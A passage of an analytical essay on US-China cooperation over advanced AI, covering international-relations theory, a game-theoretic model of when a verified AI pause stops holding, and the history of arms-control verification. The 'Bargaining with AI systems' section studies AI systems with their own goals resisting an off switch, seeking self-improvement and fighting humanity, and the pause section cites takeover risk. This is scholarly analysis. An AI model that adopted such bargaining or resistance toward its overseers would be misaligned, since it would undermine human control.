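The objection is therefore strongest against limits on general AI progress, where each side hopes to win something valuable, and weaker against cooperation on dangers that help neither side. Fearon suggests that the United States and China may share an interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He also warns that controls would be hard to design because the biological research that could produce such pathogens also has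 enormous benefits.

### Do institutions only reflect power?

Mearsheimer also doubts that institutions have much effect of their own. In his view, the most powerful states write the rules to keep or increase their share of world power. NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he describes it as essentially an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He argues that the balance of power kept the peace and that the alliance was a product of that balance.

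Mearsheimer asks for evidence of cooperation that would have failed without an institution because states feared cheating, and he argues that institutionalists have found little. Keohane studied how the International Energy Agency, a group of oil-importing democracies, handled the 1979 oil crisis, and called the result a fiasco. Lisa Martin credited the European Community with helping Britain keep its partners' sanctions on Argentina in place during the Falklands War, partly through British concessions on the Community's budget. Mearsheimer replies that cheating was not the obstacle and that the deal was easy to reach.

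Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, argue that whether an institution exists matters when power and interests are held constant. They deny ever claiming that institutions could work regardless of power. They also ask why governments spend so much on institutions if they have no effect. They dispute the account of the Falklands case as well. Some of Britain's partners faced public protests over the sanctions, and Martin did find evidence that states used the Community to ease fears that others would profit from trade with Argentina. Outside the Community, Japan at first refused to impose sanctions, and the United States gave its support only after war had broken out.

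The comparison is suggestive, but Community members differed from Japan and the United States in other ways, and Keohane and Martin admit that an ideal test is impossible because institutions rarely change while everything else stays the same. Their stronger point is that Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat. It was expanding by 1995 and had doubled its membership to 32 by 2024. A realist could attribute some of the later growth to renewed fear of Russia, but that fear does not explain why NATO survived and grew before then.

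For AI, the institutionalists' most useful argument is that institutions can provide information. Realists expect a state to prepare for the worst when it cannot see what its rival is doing. An institution that reveals this can make such preparations unnecessary. It can also ease worries about relative gains, for example by showing that neither side is benefiting much more than the other. This works only if the truth is reassuring. If inspectors found that China was catching up faster than Washington had believed, American support for the agreement might collapse even though nobody had cheated.

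Realists and institutionalists disagree less about arms control than the titles of their papers suggest. Mearsheimer explains the superpowers' Cold War arms agreements as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and satisfied both sides' concerns about cheating. A realist could accept an AI agreement on the same terms. But the balance of power in AI can change within months, so limits that suit both sides when they sign may suit only one a year later.

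### Compliance with shallow agreements

States comply with most of their treaties most of the time. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that many breaches come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity rather than deliberate cheating, and that help and discussion often work better than sanctions. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that high compliance might reflect how little the treaties require. They argued that deep agreements, meaning those that require states to depart a long way from what they would have done anyway, need stronger enforcement.

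A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Let x be the depth of a limit on AI training, from 0 for no restraint to 1 for full restraint. Each state gains 2x from its rival's restraint and pays x² for its own, so the first steps are cheap and later ones cost more. Keeping the agreement is worth 2x − x² per round. Cheating is worth 2x in the first round and nothing once the agreement collapses. Cooperation therefore requires

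δ ≥ x²/2x = x/2.

A δ of 0.05 is enough to sustain a tenth of full restraint, and states whose δ is 0.9 could tolerate a detection lag of 28 rounds. They would have an excellent compliance record but get only 19 per cent of the benefit of full restraint. At half restraint, they could tolerate a lag of 13 rounds and would get 75 per cent of the benefit. Full restraint needs a δ of 0.5, and they could tolerate a lag of only six rounds. The exact percentages depend on how much states are assumed to give up through restraint, but if the first steps require little sacrifice, an intermediate level of restraint may be better than either extreme.

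Ronald Mitchell's 1994 research on oil pollution at sea partly answers Downs and his colleagues. Tankers used to wash out their tanks and discharge the oily water into the ocean. Keohane and Martin report that compliance depended on the kind of rule, and that new rules about ships' tanks dramatically reduced deliberate discharges. Officials can inspect a tank in port, but it is hard to catch a ship discharging oil at sea at night. The tank rules required shipowners to buy expensive equipment, so it is hard to dismiss the result as compliance with a rule that required nothing of them.

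The study shows that good design can make a demanding rule work. But cheating by another country's tankers posed no military threat, so the study does not show that design alone would be enough when national survival is at stake. A government that reports perfect compliance with an AI agreement should therefore have to show what it gave up to comply.

### Bargaining over the terms

Two governments that both want a limit still have to agree on which limit to adopt. Suppose Washington proposes freezing each country's computing power at its present level, which would preserve any American lead, while Beijing proposes equal ceilings, which would require larger cuts from whichever country has more. Each might prefer the other's plan to an unlimited race and still hold out for its own.

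In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that in nearly all international cooperation, states must first bargain over the terms of an agreement and then enforce it. The prisoner's dilemma represents only the enforcement problem. A long shadow of the future helps states enforce an agreement but also gives them a reason to bargain harder, since they will live with the terms for longer.

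For example, suppose that two possible agreements would each give one state 4 per round and the other 2. Until the states agree, both get the mutual-defection payoff of 1. A state could accept the worse terms now and get 2 in every round. Or it could hold out for n rounds until its rival gives in, and get 4 in every round after that. Holding out is better if

1 + 3δⁿ > 2,

or if δⁿ is greater than one third. At a δ of 0.8, it is worth holding out for up to four rounds. At 0.95, it is worth holding out for up to 21. The example assumes that the state knows when its rival will give in. In reality, neither side knows the other's minimum terms, and each has an incentive to bluff, so both may hold out at once.

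Fearon thinks this explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than a theory focused on cheating. A 1993 border agreement between China and India illustrates the same conflict over terms. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point (2024)* notes that the agreement reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after their 1962 war. India gained some goodwill but got less of the disputed territory than it wanted. On this view, the usual contrast between absolute and relative gains is misleading, because any division of a fixed good leaves one side with more and the other with less.

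Keohane and Martin reply that institutions can help here too, by providing a focal point, an agreement that stands out as the obvious choice. For instance, an equal ceiling may attract support simply because equality is easy to recognise. But a focal point can favour one side, and the other side may propose a different one.

States lose more from delay when they face a shared danger. If racing while the talks continue is worth 0 per round instead of 1, a state with a δ of 0.95 should hold out for at most 13 rounds instead of 21. That is still a long time if AI companies release stronger models every few months. Governments that expect a short race have less reason to haggle, but also less reason to keep any agreement they reach.

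### Shifting power and decisive advantage

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should prefer to divide the disputed prize without fighting. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement that both would prefer to war. Goldstein gives the standard model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. If the prize is worth 1, each side has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize, then each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

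Even rational states may fight, for two main reasons. Each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate both. They may also face a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later have a reason to break it.

Rapid changes in power cause commitment problems. Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, that the discount factor δ is 0.9, and that a war would settle all later divisions but permanently shrink the prize by a fifth. The declining state has an even chance of winning now, so war is worth 0.4 a year to it, or 4 in total. Next year its chance will fall to 10 per cent, and its rival will then have to offer it only 0.08 a year to avoid war. Even if the rival gives it the entire prize this year, peace is worth only 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The rival could promise to be more generous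 later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger, so the declining state does better to attack now.

If the same fall takes eight years, at five percentage points a year, war is avoidable. In the first year, the rival can offer the whole prize, and the declining state will still be strong enough the next year to demand 0.36 a year. Peace can therefore be worth up to 4.24 to the declining state, compared with 4 for war, and a peaceful bargain remains possible in each later year. Goldstein cites a 1996 paper in which Fearon reached this conclusion about gradual shifts.

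Powell (2006) found that the same basic mechanism underlies preventive war, in which a state attacks before its rival grows stronger, and preemptive attack, in which a state attacks because it fears being attacked first. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of preventive action.

AI could suddenly shift the balance of power. If Washington and Beijing agreed not to build superintelligence and one of them secretly did so, its system might disable the other's weapons and AI projects, so that the other could no longer enforce the agreement by threatening to retaliate. A government that foresees this may refuse to sign, or may attack its rival's data centres before the system is ready. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such commitment problems create a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

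In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would give anyone such a decisive lead. To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy a rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment, or intercept nearly everything that survived. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or even hide nuclear devices in the attacker's territory. Building factories and training forces for new weapons would also give the other side time to respond.

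This is a strong argument against the idea that the winner of an AI race could safely conquer a nuclear power. Fearon allows for exceptions, such as an AI that could control people's minds, but he considers them fanciful. His argument is less helpful on how to enforce an AI agreement. A nuclear threat is credible when a country's survival is at stake, but much less credible as punishment for a secret training run, so a cheat might still gain a lasting economic or technological lead without risking nuclear war. The victim would have to rely on sanctions or on resuming the race, and the latter would be a poor punishment if the victim had already fallen too far behind.

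Leaders may also attack because they wrongly believe a rival is about to win. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect from AI than on what it can do. He notes that a government with this belief may still not want to attack. China, for example, might be content to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then follow quickly. He suggests that states could discourage attacks by protecting their AI facilities, threatening retaliation or offering reassurance, such as an agreement to share technology. Reassurance addresses the fear most directly, but a state that promises to share the benefits of superintelligence could break that promise once it becomes much stronger, so sharing would have to begin while both sides could still punish a breach.

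### Bargaining with AI systems

Goldstein applies this theory to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals of their own. Such systems would be hard to assess as opponents, because a general cannot judge from a multiple-choice test score how likely an AI is to win a war, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may use surprising strategies elsewhere. The two sides could therefore disagree about who would win, which can leave no settlement that both prefer to fighting.

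The balance of power between humans and AI systems could also change quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes with sudden jumps in particular abilities, and may eventually improve themselves. Some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power, to humans if an AI accepted an off switch and to the AI if humans let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either issue, because even a limited concession shifts power towards the other side.

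Once a war began, both sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. This is a stag hunt, and each side does better to show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often relied on focal points such as coastlines, or on the convention against using nuclear weapons. An AI without territory or civilians might not share enough of these focal points and conventions with humans.

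Goldstein considers conflict between humanity and AI, so his conclusions do not transfer directly to AI agents that act for rival states. Two such agents might find shared focal points more easily, particularly if their developers had trained them on similar human writing. The problems of measurement and changing power would remain. Suppose that an American and a Chinese cyber-defence agent agree not to attack hospitals in each other's countries. If China replaces its agent with a much stronger model the next day, the American agent cannot assume that the new model will keep the agreement, or that a violation could be punished.

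Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities to slow such shifts in power. A cap would make agreements with AI systems easier to keep, but rival governments would have to agree on it and then resist exceeding it.

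## A model of an AI pause and when it stops holding

Plan A is a detailed proposal for how the United States and China could agree on a cap and keep to it. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

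*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the terms. The two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power (compute), inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and researchers work in the open.

The economist Li Gan built a model to test whether a pause of this kind would hold. In the main example, the pause holds for about 19 months, well short of Plan A's five years. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The model is more useful for working out what a pause depends on.

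### How long a country has to respond

Suppose a leader and a follower both stop improving their models, and the follower then secretly starts again. The leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. The time it has for this is the response window. If restarting takes no time, the window is as long as the follower's catch-up time.

Gan's figures for the two countries come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. The second figure is larger because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

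In a simplified example, suppose the follower is 30 points behind on some scale of ability. Its own research gains it 1 point a month, and borrowing from the leader closes 13 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first it gains 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 points a month, and at that pace it would close a 30-point gap in about six months. But if the leader halts, the follower has less to borrow as the gap narrows, so it takes about 12 months to catch up (ln(1 + 3.9)/0.13). In Gan's full model, where better AI also speeds up research, borrowing supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and catching up also takes 12 months.

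The leader could cheat too. Gan does not derive its rival's response window in the same way, but simply sets it at 12 months.

### The price of deterrence

In the example, each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both race, and a country that breaks out successfully gets all of it. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

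| Outcome for one country | Chance of no catastrophe | Value if there is none | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out successfully | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. A country that catches its rival advancing in time can restart its own programme, and both then get the racing payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because a country that kept pausing while its rival advanced would get only 0.6.

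Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a cheat, and let w be the response window in months. If findings arrive at random, the chance that a cheat gets through the whole window undetected is e^(−mw). Cheating on a rival that pauses is therefore worth

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

Cheating does not pay if this is at most 2.5, the payoff from mutual restraint. Rearranging gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or

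m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout and would have only about a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the window. That is enough to deter cheating because the cheat gains 0.7 over cooperating if the breakout succeeds but loses 1.5 if caught. The 32 per cent chance of that loss roughly offsets the 68 per cent chance of the gain.

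A breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that valued control a little more than Gan assumes, or thought itself unusually good at hiding, would cheat and probably succeed. To cut its chance of success to 10 per cent, inspectors would need to average about 0.19 findings a month (ln(10)/12).

Neither country would pay for that much monitoring. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 and racing is worth 1.0, so a country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Even at that level, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time.

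### Why time runs out

Both limits on m can be met only if 0.383/w is at most 0.056, so the response window w must be at least 6.89 months. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the countries can agree. But they keep building data centres during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause therefore does research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and catches up sooner.

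| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the window is shorter than 6.89 months. By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would rather race for 1.0. The follower's models are no closer to the leader's in ability than on the first day, so a government that watched only that gap would miss the change. In the usual commitment problem, by contrast, one side visibly grows stronger.

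The date is sensitive to several of the assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60 per cent of control in a race | 2.9 |

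When monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months. The proposed pause in the example lasts 36 months, and by month 31.8 less time remains than a cheater would need to catch up. The model does not cover the months after that. When monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which they do not have even on the first day.

Safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. If inspectors also verify that the follower does as much of it as the leader, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. The payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and each country is willing to spend more on monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

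The value of control matters as much as any of these. Gan sets it at 4 but concedes that no evidence guides that choice. Raising the value to 5 would increase the payoff from a successful breakout to 4.0 and the window the countries need to about 8.1 months. Cooperation would then end around month 14.

### How Plan A compares with the example

Plan A's slower compute growth would give the countries longer than 19 months. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the plan's assumption that compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040, or about 25% to 100%. In Gan's example, compute quadruples every year. At the middle of Plan A's range, research capacity would take about 4.7 years to grow as much as it does in Gan's first 18.9 months, which would cover most of a five-year pause. But Forethought also reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times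 as much compute speeds up AI progress about fivefold, while Gan's assumption implies about threefold. Using the fivefold estimate shortens the 4.7 years to 3.4.

Monitoring could also be much cheaper than Gan assumes. At the start of the main example, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing the AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, estimate that the first verification hardware would cost under ten billion dollars and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If equipment at that price could find a hidden programme as often as the model requires, the expense would hardly limit the pause.

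But Plan A would also make the two countries more alike, which shortens the window. Forethought puts the United States' share of the world's compute before the deal at 80 per cent and China's at 8 per cent. By 2040 the shares would be 35 and 20 per cent, and published research would give both countries the same algorithms. Gan finds that a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Those two countries could never agree to a pause at the original cost of monitoring, but they could at half that cost.

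If the countries are also equal in ability, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead the cheater needs before its rival can no longer respond. If it needs as much progress as it would make in the first 12 months of an all-out race, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If it needs only six months' worth, cooperation cannot begin.

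Compute also accumulates during a pause, so if the agreement collapses, AI could advance far faster than if nobody had paused. The AI Futures Project says this danger is why Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. Chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them permission to run.

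Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could not destroy the American data centres without losing its own, and the Americans might already have copied their new model elsewhere, so China might prefer to race. In Gan's model, the victim gains by restarting, so its threat to do so is credible. But a victim that destroyed both countries' data centres could easily end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

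Forethought would rather begin by halting the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model, this would keep the window from shrinking, since it shrinks only because the follower's research capacity grows. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do and that, in Forethought's view, AI made stronger through extra compute is probably easier to keep safe than AI made stronger through new algorithms.

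Plan A may be more likely to fail because the deal breaks down than because someone cheats in secret. A comment in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, gives a chance of around 10 per cent that a covert project would reach top-expert level undetected before 2040, and around 50 per cent that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. For example, a new president might withdraw, which inspectors cannot prevent.

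### When a race is too dangerous to threaten

Greater danger makes cooperation easier in the models of Abraham and of Roussel and their colleagues, but it can make it harder in Gan's model. The only punishment for cheating there is to resume the race, and the other side may not dare to do that if the race is likely to kill everyone.

The AI Futures Project's scenario is much riskier than the main example, with a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover if AI is developed at full speed. Using that figure in Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if they first pause together for 36 months. A leader facing these odds would keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the leader's threat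 to race credible, and cooperation is possible until month 10.4.

A lower risk does not help either. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but a pause is worth so much less that cooperation is possible only until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 5.3.

The 2.3 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish developing top-expert AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without this assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79 per cent instead of 7 per cent, because the slower country keeps developing its AI after the first has finished.

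Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader during the pause is enough to win. Yet in the simulation, even a follower that cheats from the first day and is never caught reaches top-expert AI after the leader. The leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and gets there at month 39.6 because its research is much faster. A breakout is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something decisive, such as disabling the leader's AI programme before it restarts. If winning means reaching top-expert AI first, the follower has much less reason to cheat than the model implies.

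### Two other models of racing and cheating

Gan contrasts the model with earlier work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager. In their 2024 model of international technology races, how carefully countries develop a technology depends on how much they know about each other's capabilities. This uncertainty and the size of the winner's advantage affect the risk of disaster. In Gan's model, inspectors always report the truth and both governments know how large the gap is. The model therefore can't show what happens if Washington wrongly believes that Beijing is about to catch up, though it does show how the time to respond changes from month to month.

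Dasdan analysed a repeated game in which any alarm ends cooperation permanently. With Gan's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation in that game would require only about a 5 per cent chance of detection in each round, compared with 32 per cent over the whole window in Gan's game. The threshold is lower in the repeated game because a country that cheats has to escape detection again in every round, and it loses the benefits of future cooperation even if it is caught late. In Gan's game, a country that hides its cheating until the window closes has won for good, so later detection makes no difference.

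Which model fits better depends on how decisive a breakout would be. A secret training run that yielded a modest commercial advantage would resemble a round of Dasdan's game, while one that let a country disable its rival's AI programme would be closer to Gan's. Neither model includes false alarms.

### What monitoring cannot settle

Even with enough monitoring, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to advance is certain to get 1.0 if it also advances. If it pauses, it gets 1.0 only if it catches the rival in time, and 0.6 otherwise. Monitoring thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

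A pause is particularly fragile at the minimum level of monitoring. If its rival pauses, a country does equally well by cheating or pausing, so it has reason to pause only if it is certain that the rival will. If monitoring produces 0.05 findings a month instead of 0.032, a country does better by pausing at the start if it thinks its rival is more than about 43 per cent likely to pause. Governments that distrust each other might therefore want to buy more monitoring than deterrence requires, even though the countries in Gan's model prefer the cheapest level that works.

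The cost of monitoring in the model includes only the resources used, not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Gan leaves these out although he cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a state's security. Including such losses could easily rule out the pause. If they raised the cost of monitoring by three quarters, the two countries could not agree to a pause even on the first day.

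## What the record of agreements between rivals shows

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the secrets Gan's model leaves out are the main reason rivals seldom limit their weapons. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles.

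### The transparency–security trade-off

Arms control agreements between rivals are usually thought to be rare because each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this fear doesn't fully explain the rarity, because an honest state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. They argue that states refuse inspections because these reveal more than whether a state is complying. For example, an officer who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

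For a deal to work, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with war or an arms race. Some invented numbers show how the requirements can collide. Let δ be 0.9, and let peace be worth 10 in total for the two states to divide. If war comes now, the monitoring state gets 5.5 and the other gets 3, so war destroys 1.5. A state that arms successfully can demand 8. Each round of secret arming costs 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success, so the temptation to cheat is

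0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.8.

The most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance is the 1.5 that peace saves. The cheat loses this reward if its arming succeeds, which the other side would notice at once, or if monitoring catches it first. With τ as the chance that monitoring catches an attempt in a given round, the expected loss is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1.5.

This is at least 0.8 when τ is at least 0.49. If satellites and spies can raise τ to 0.49, the states need no inspections. If they can raise it only to 0.2, inspectors have to supply the rest, and what the inspectors learn improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war.

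| War value that passes to the inspecting state with each extra 10 points of detection | Detection needed to deter cheating | Highest detection at which both states would keep the deal | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 55% | 81% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 64% | 51% | No |

The first row illustrates one of the paper's more surprising results, that if inspections reveal nothing of military value, some level of inspection makes a deal possible however strong the temptation to cheat. The model ignores false alarms. In its main version only one state can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that the main results hold when both can.

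After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits, above all to Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the programmes and protecting Saddam's life. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to think that a thorough inspection might help someone kill him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

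Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up to inspectors and the 2003 war would not have happened. They have strong evidence for the first claim from recordings of Saddam's own meetings. The second assumes that Washington invaded mainly because of the weapons and would have believed a clean report.

States may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, France would not accept limits on armies and air forces without inspections, and Britain would not accept inspections. The British Admiralty admitted privately that some of its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". If inspectors had exposed this, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

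In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) argues that governments today seldom get far enough to face this problem, because they must first want a deal and they rarely feel the need for one until something frightens them. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, a short history from the American diplomats' association, likewise credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with the first push towards nuclear arms control. Weisiger adds that a government that looks eager for a deal invites its rival to demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine.

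The two explanations are compatible, since one is about why willing states fail and the other is about why so many are unwilling. But in most of Coe and Vaynman's cases, negotiations had begun, so the cases are a poor guide to how often secrecy rather than indifference prevents arms control.

### Technology that is hard to tell apart

Nearly all technology has both civilian and military uses, yet states have still limited some of it. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two properties explain which technologies states can limit. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, a close inspection reveals more about the rest of the military and economy.

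They classified 24 weapons technologies by these properties, counting a technology twice if it changed over time, and compared the classifications with attempts to control the technologies.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements with several kinds of monitoring. | Warships, aircraft, tanks. Agreements that relied on intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
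| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production, chemical weapons. Agreements on a narrow range of activities, some with intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology. One agreement, with no effective verification. |

Nuclear technology shows why it matters how closely a technology is integrated with the rest of the economy and the armed forces. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only an inspector inside can tell which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials discussed inspections with the Americans in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets but mentioned no wider danger to their security.

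Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell of the table the "dead zone". Their main example is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons, which failed in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems. Bad relations cannot fully explain the failure, because the two governments signed agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987.

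Earlier talks show how hard it is to isolate one cause of an agreement. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972, in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but could not tell the space programme from the missile force because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the two could be told apart because only the missiles were in underground silos. Both explanations are careful, and Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers.

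Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and AI will have so many uses that a government would hesitate to let a rival inspect its systems. They conclude that these problems will doom agreements to limit military AI.

That conclusion goes beyond their data. They studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but left out components such as microprocessors because they thought states had little to gain from limiting those. A cap on the computing power used for training would limit components of this kind.

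Distinguishability also matters only if an agreement permits civilian uses and forbids military ones. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the interwar powers could have avoided the problem by banning all motor vehicles, if they had been willing to give up tractors and lorries. A cap on every very large training run, whatever its purpose, would work the same way. It would also sacrifice some civilian benefits, though far fewer than a ban on motor vehicles would have.

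Other writers are less pessimistic about computing power. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of verification. They are big, fixed and use a lot of electricity, but one cluster of chips may serve both commercial customers and intelligence agencies. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that substantial preparation could reduce the problems of verification to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before. That preparation would include developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing private information.

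### Six agreements compared

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Large warships | Spies and press reports | Held for over a decade, until Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Dangerous conduct by ships and aircraft | Crews' own observations, yearly meetings | Outlasted the Soviet Union |
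| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections for 13 years, then intelligence alone | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the United States left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and measurements of the air | The parties ended nearly all production |
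| START I (1991) | 1,600 launchers and 6,000 warheads for each side | Inspections, data exchange and satellites | Both sides met the limits by 2001, and the treaty expired in 2009 |

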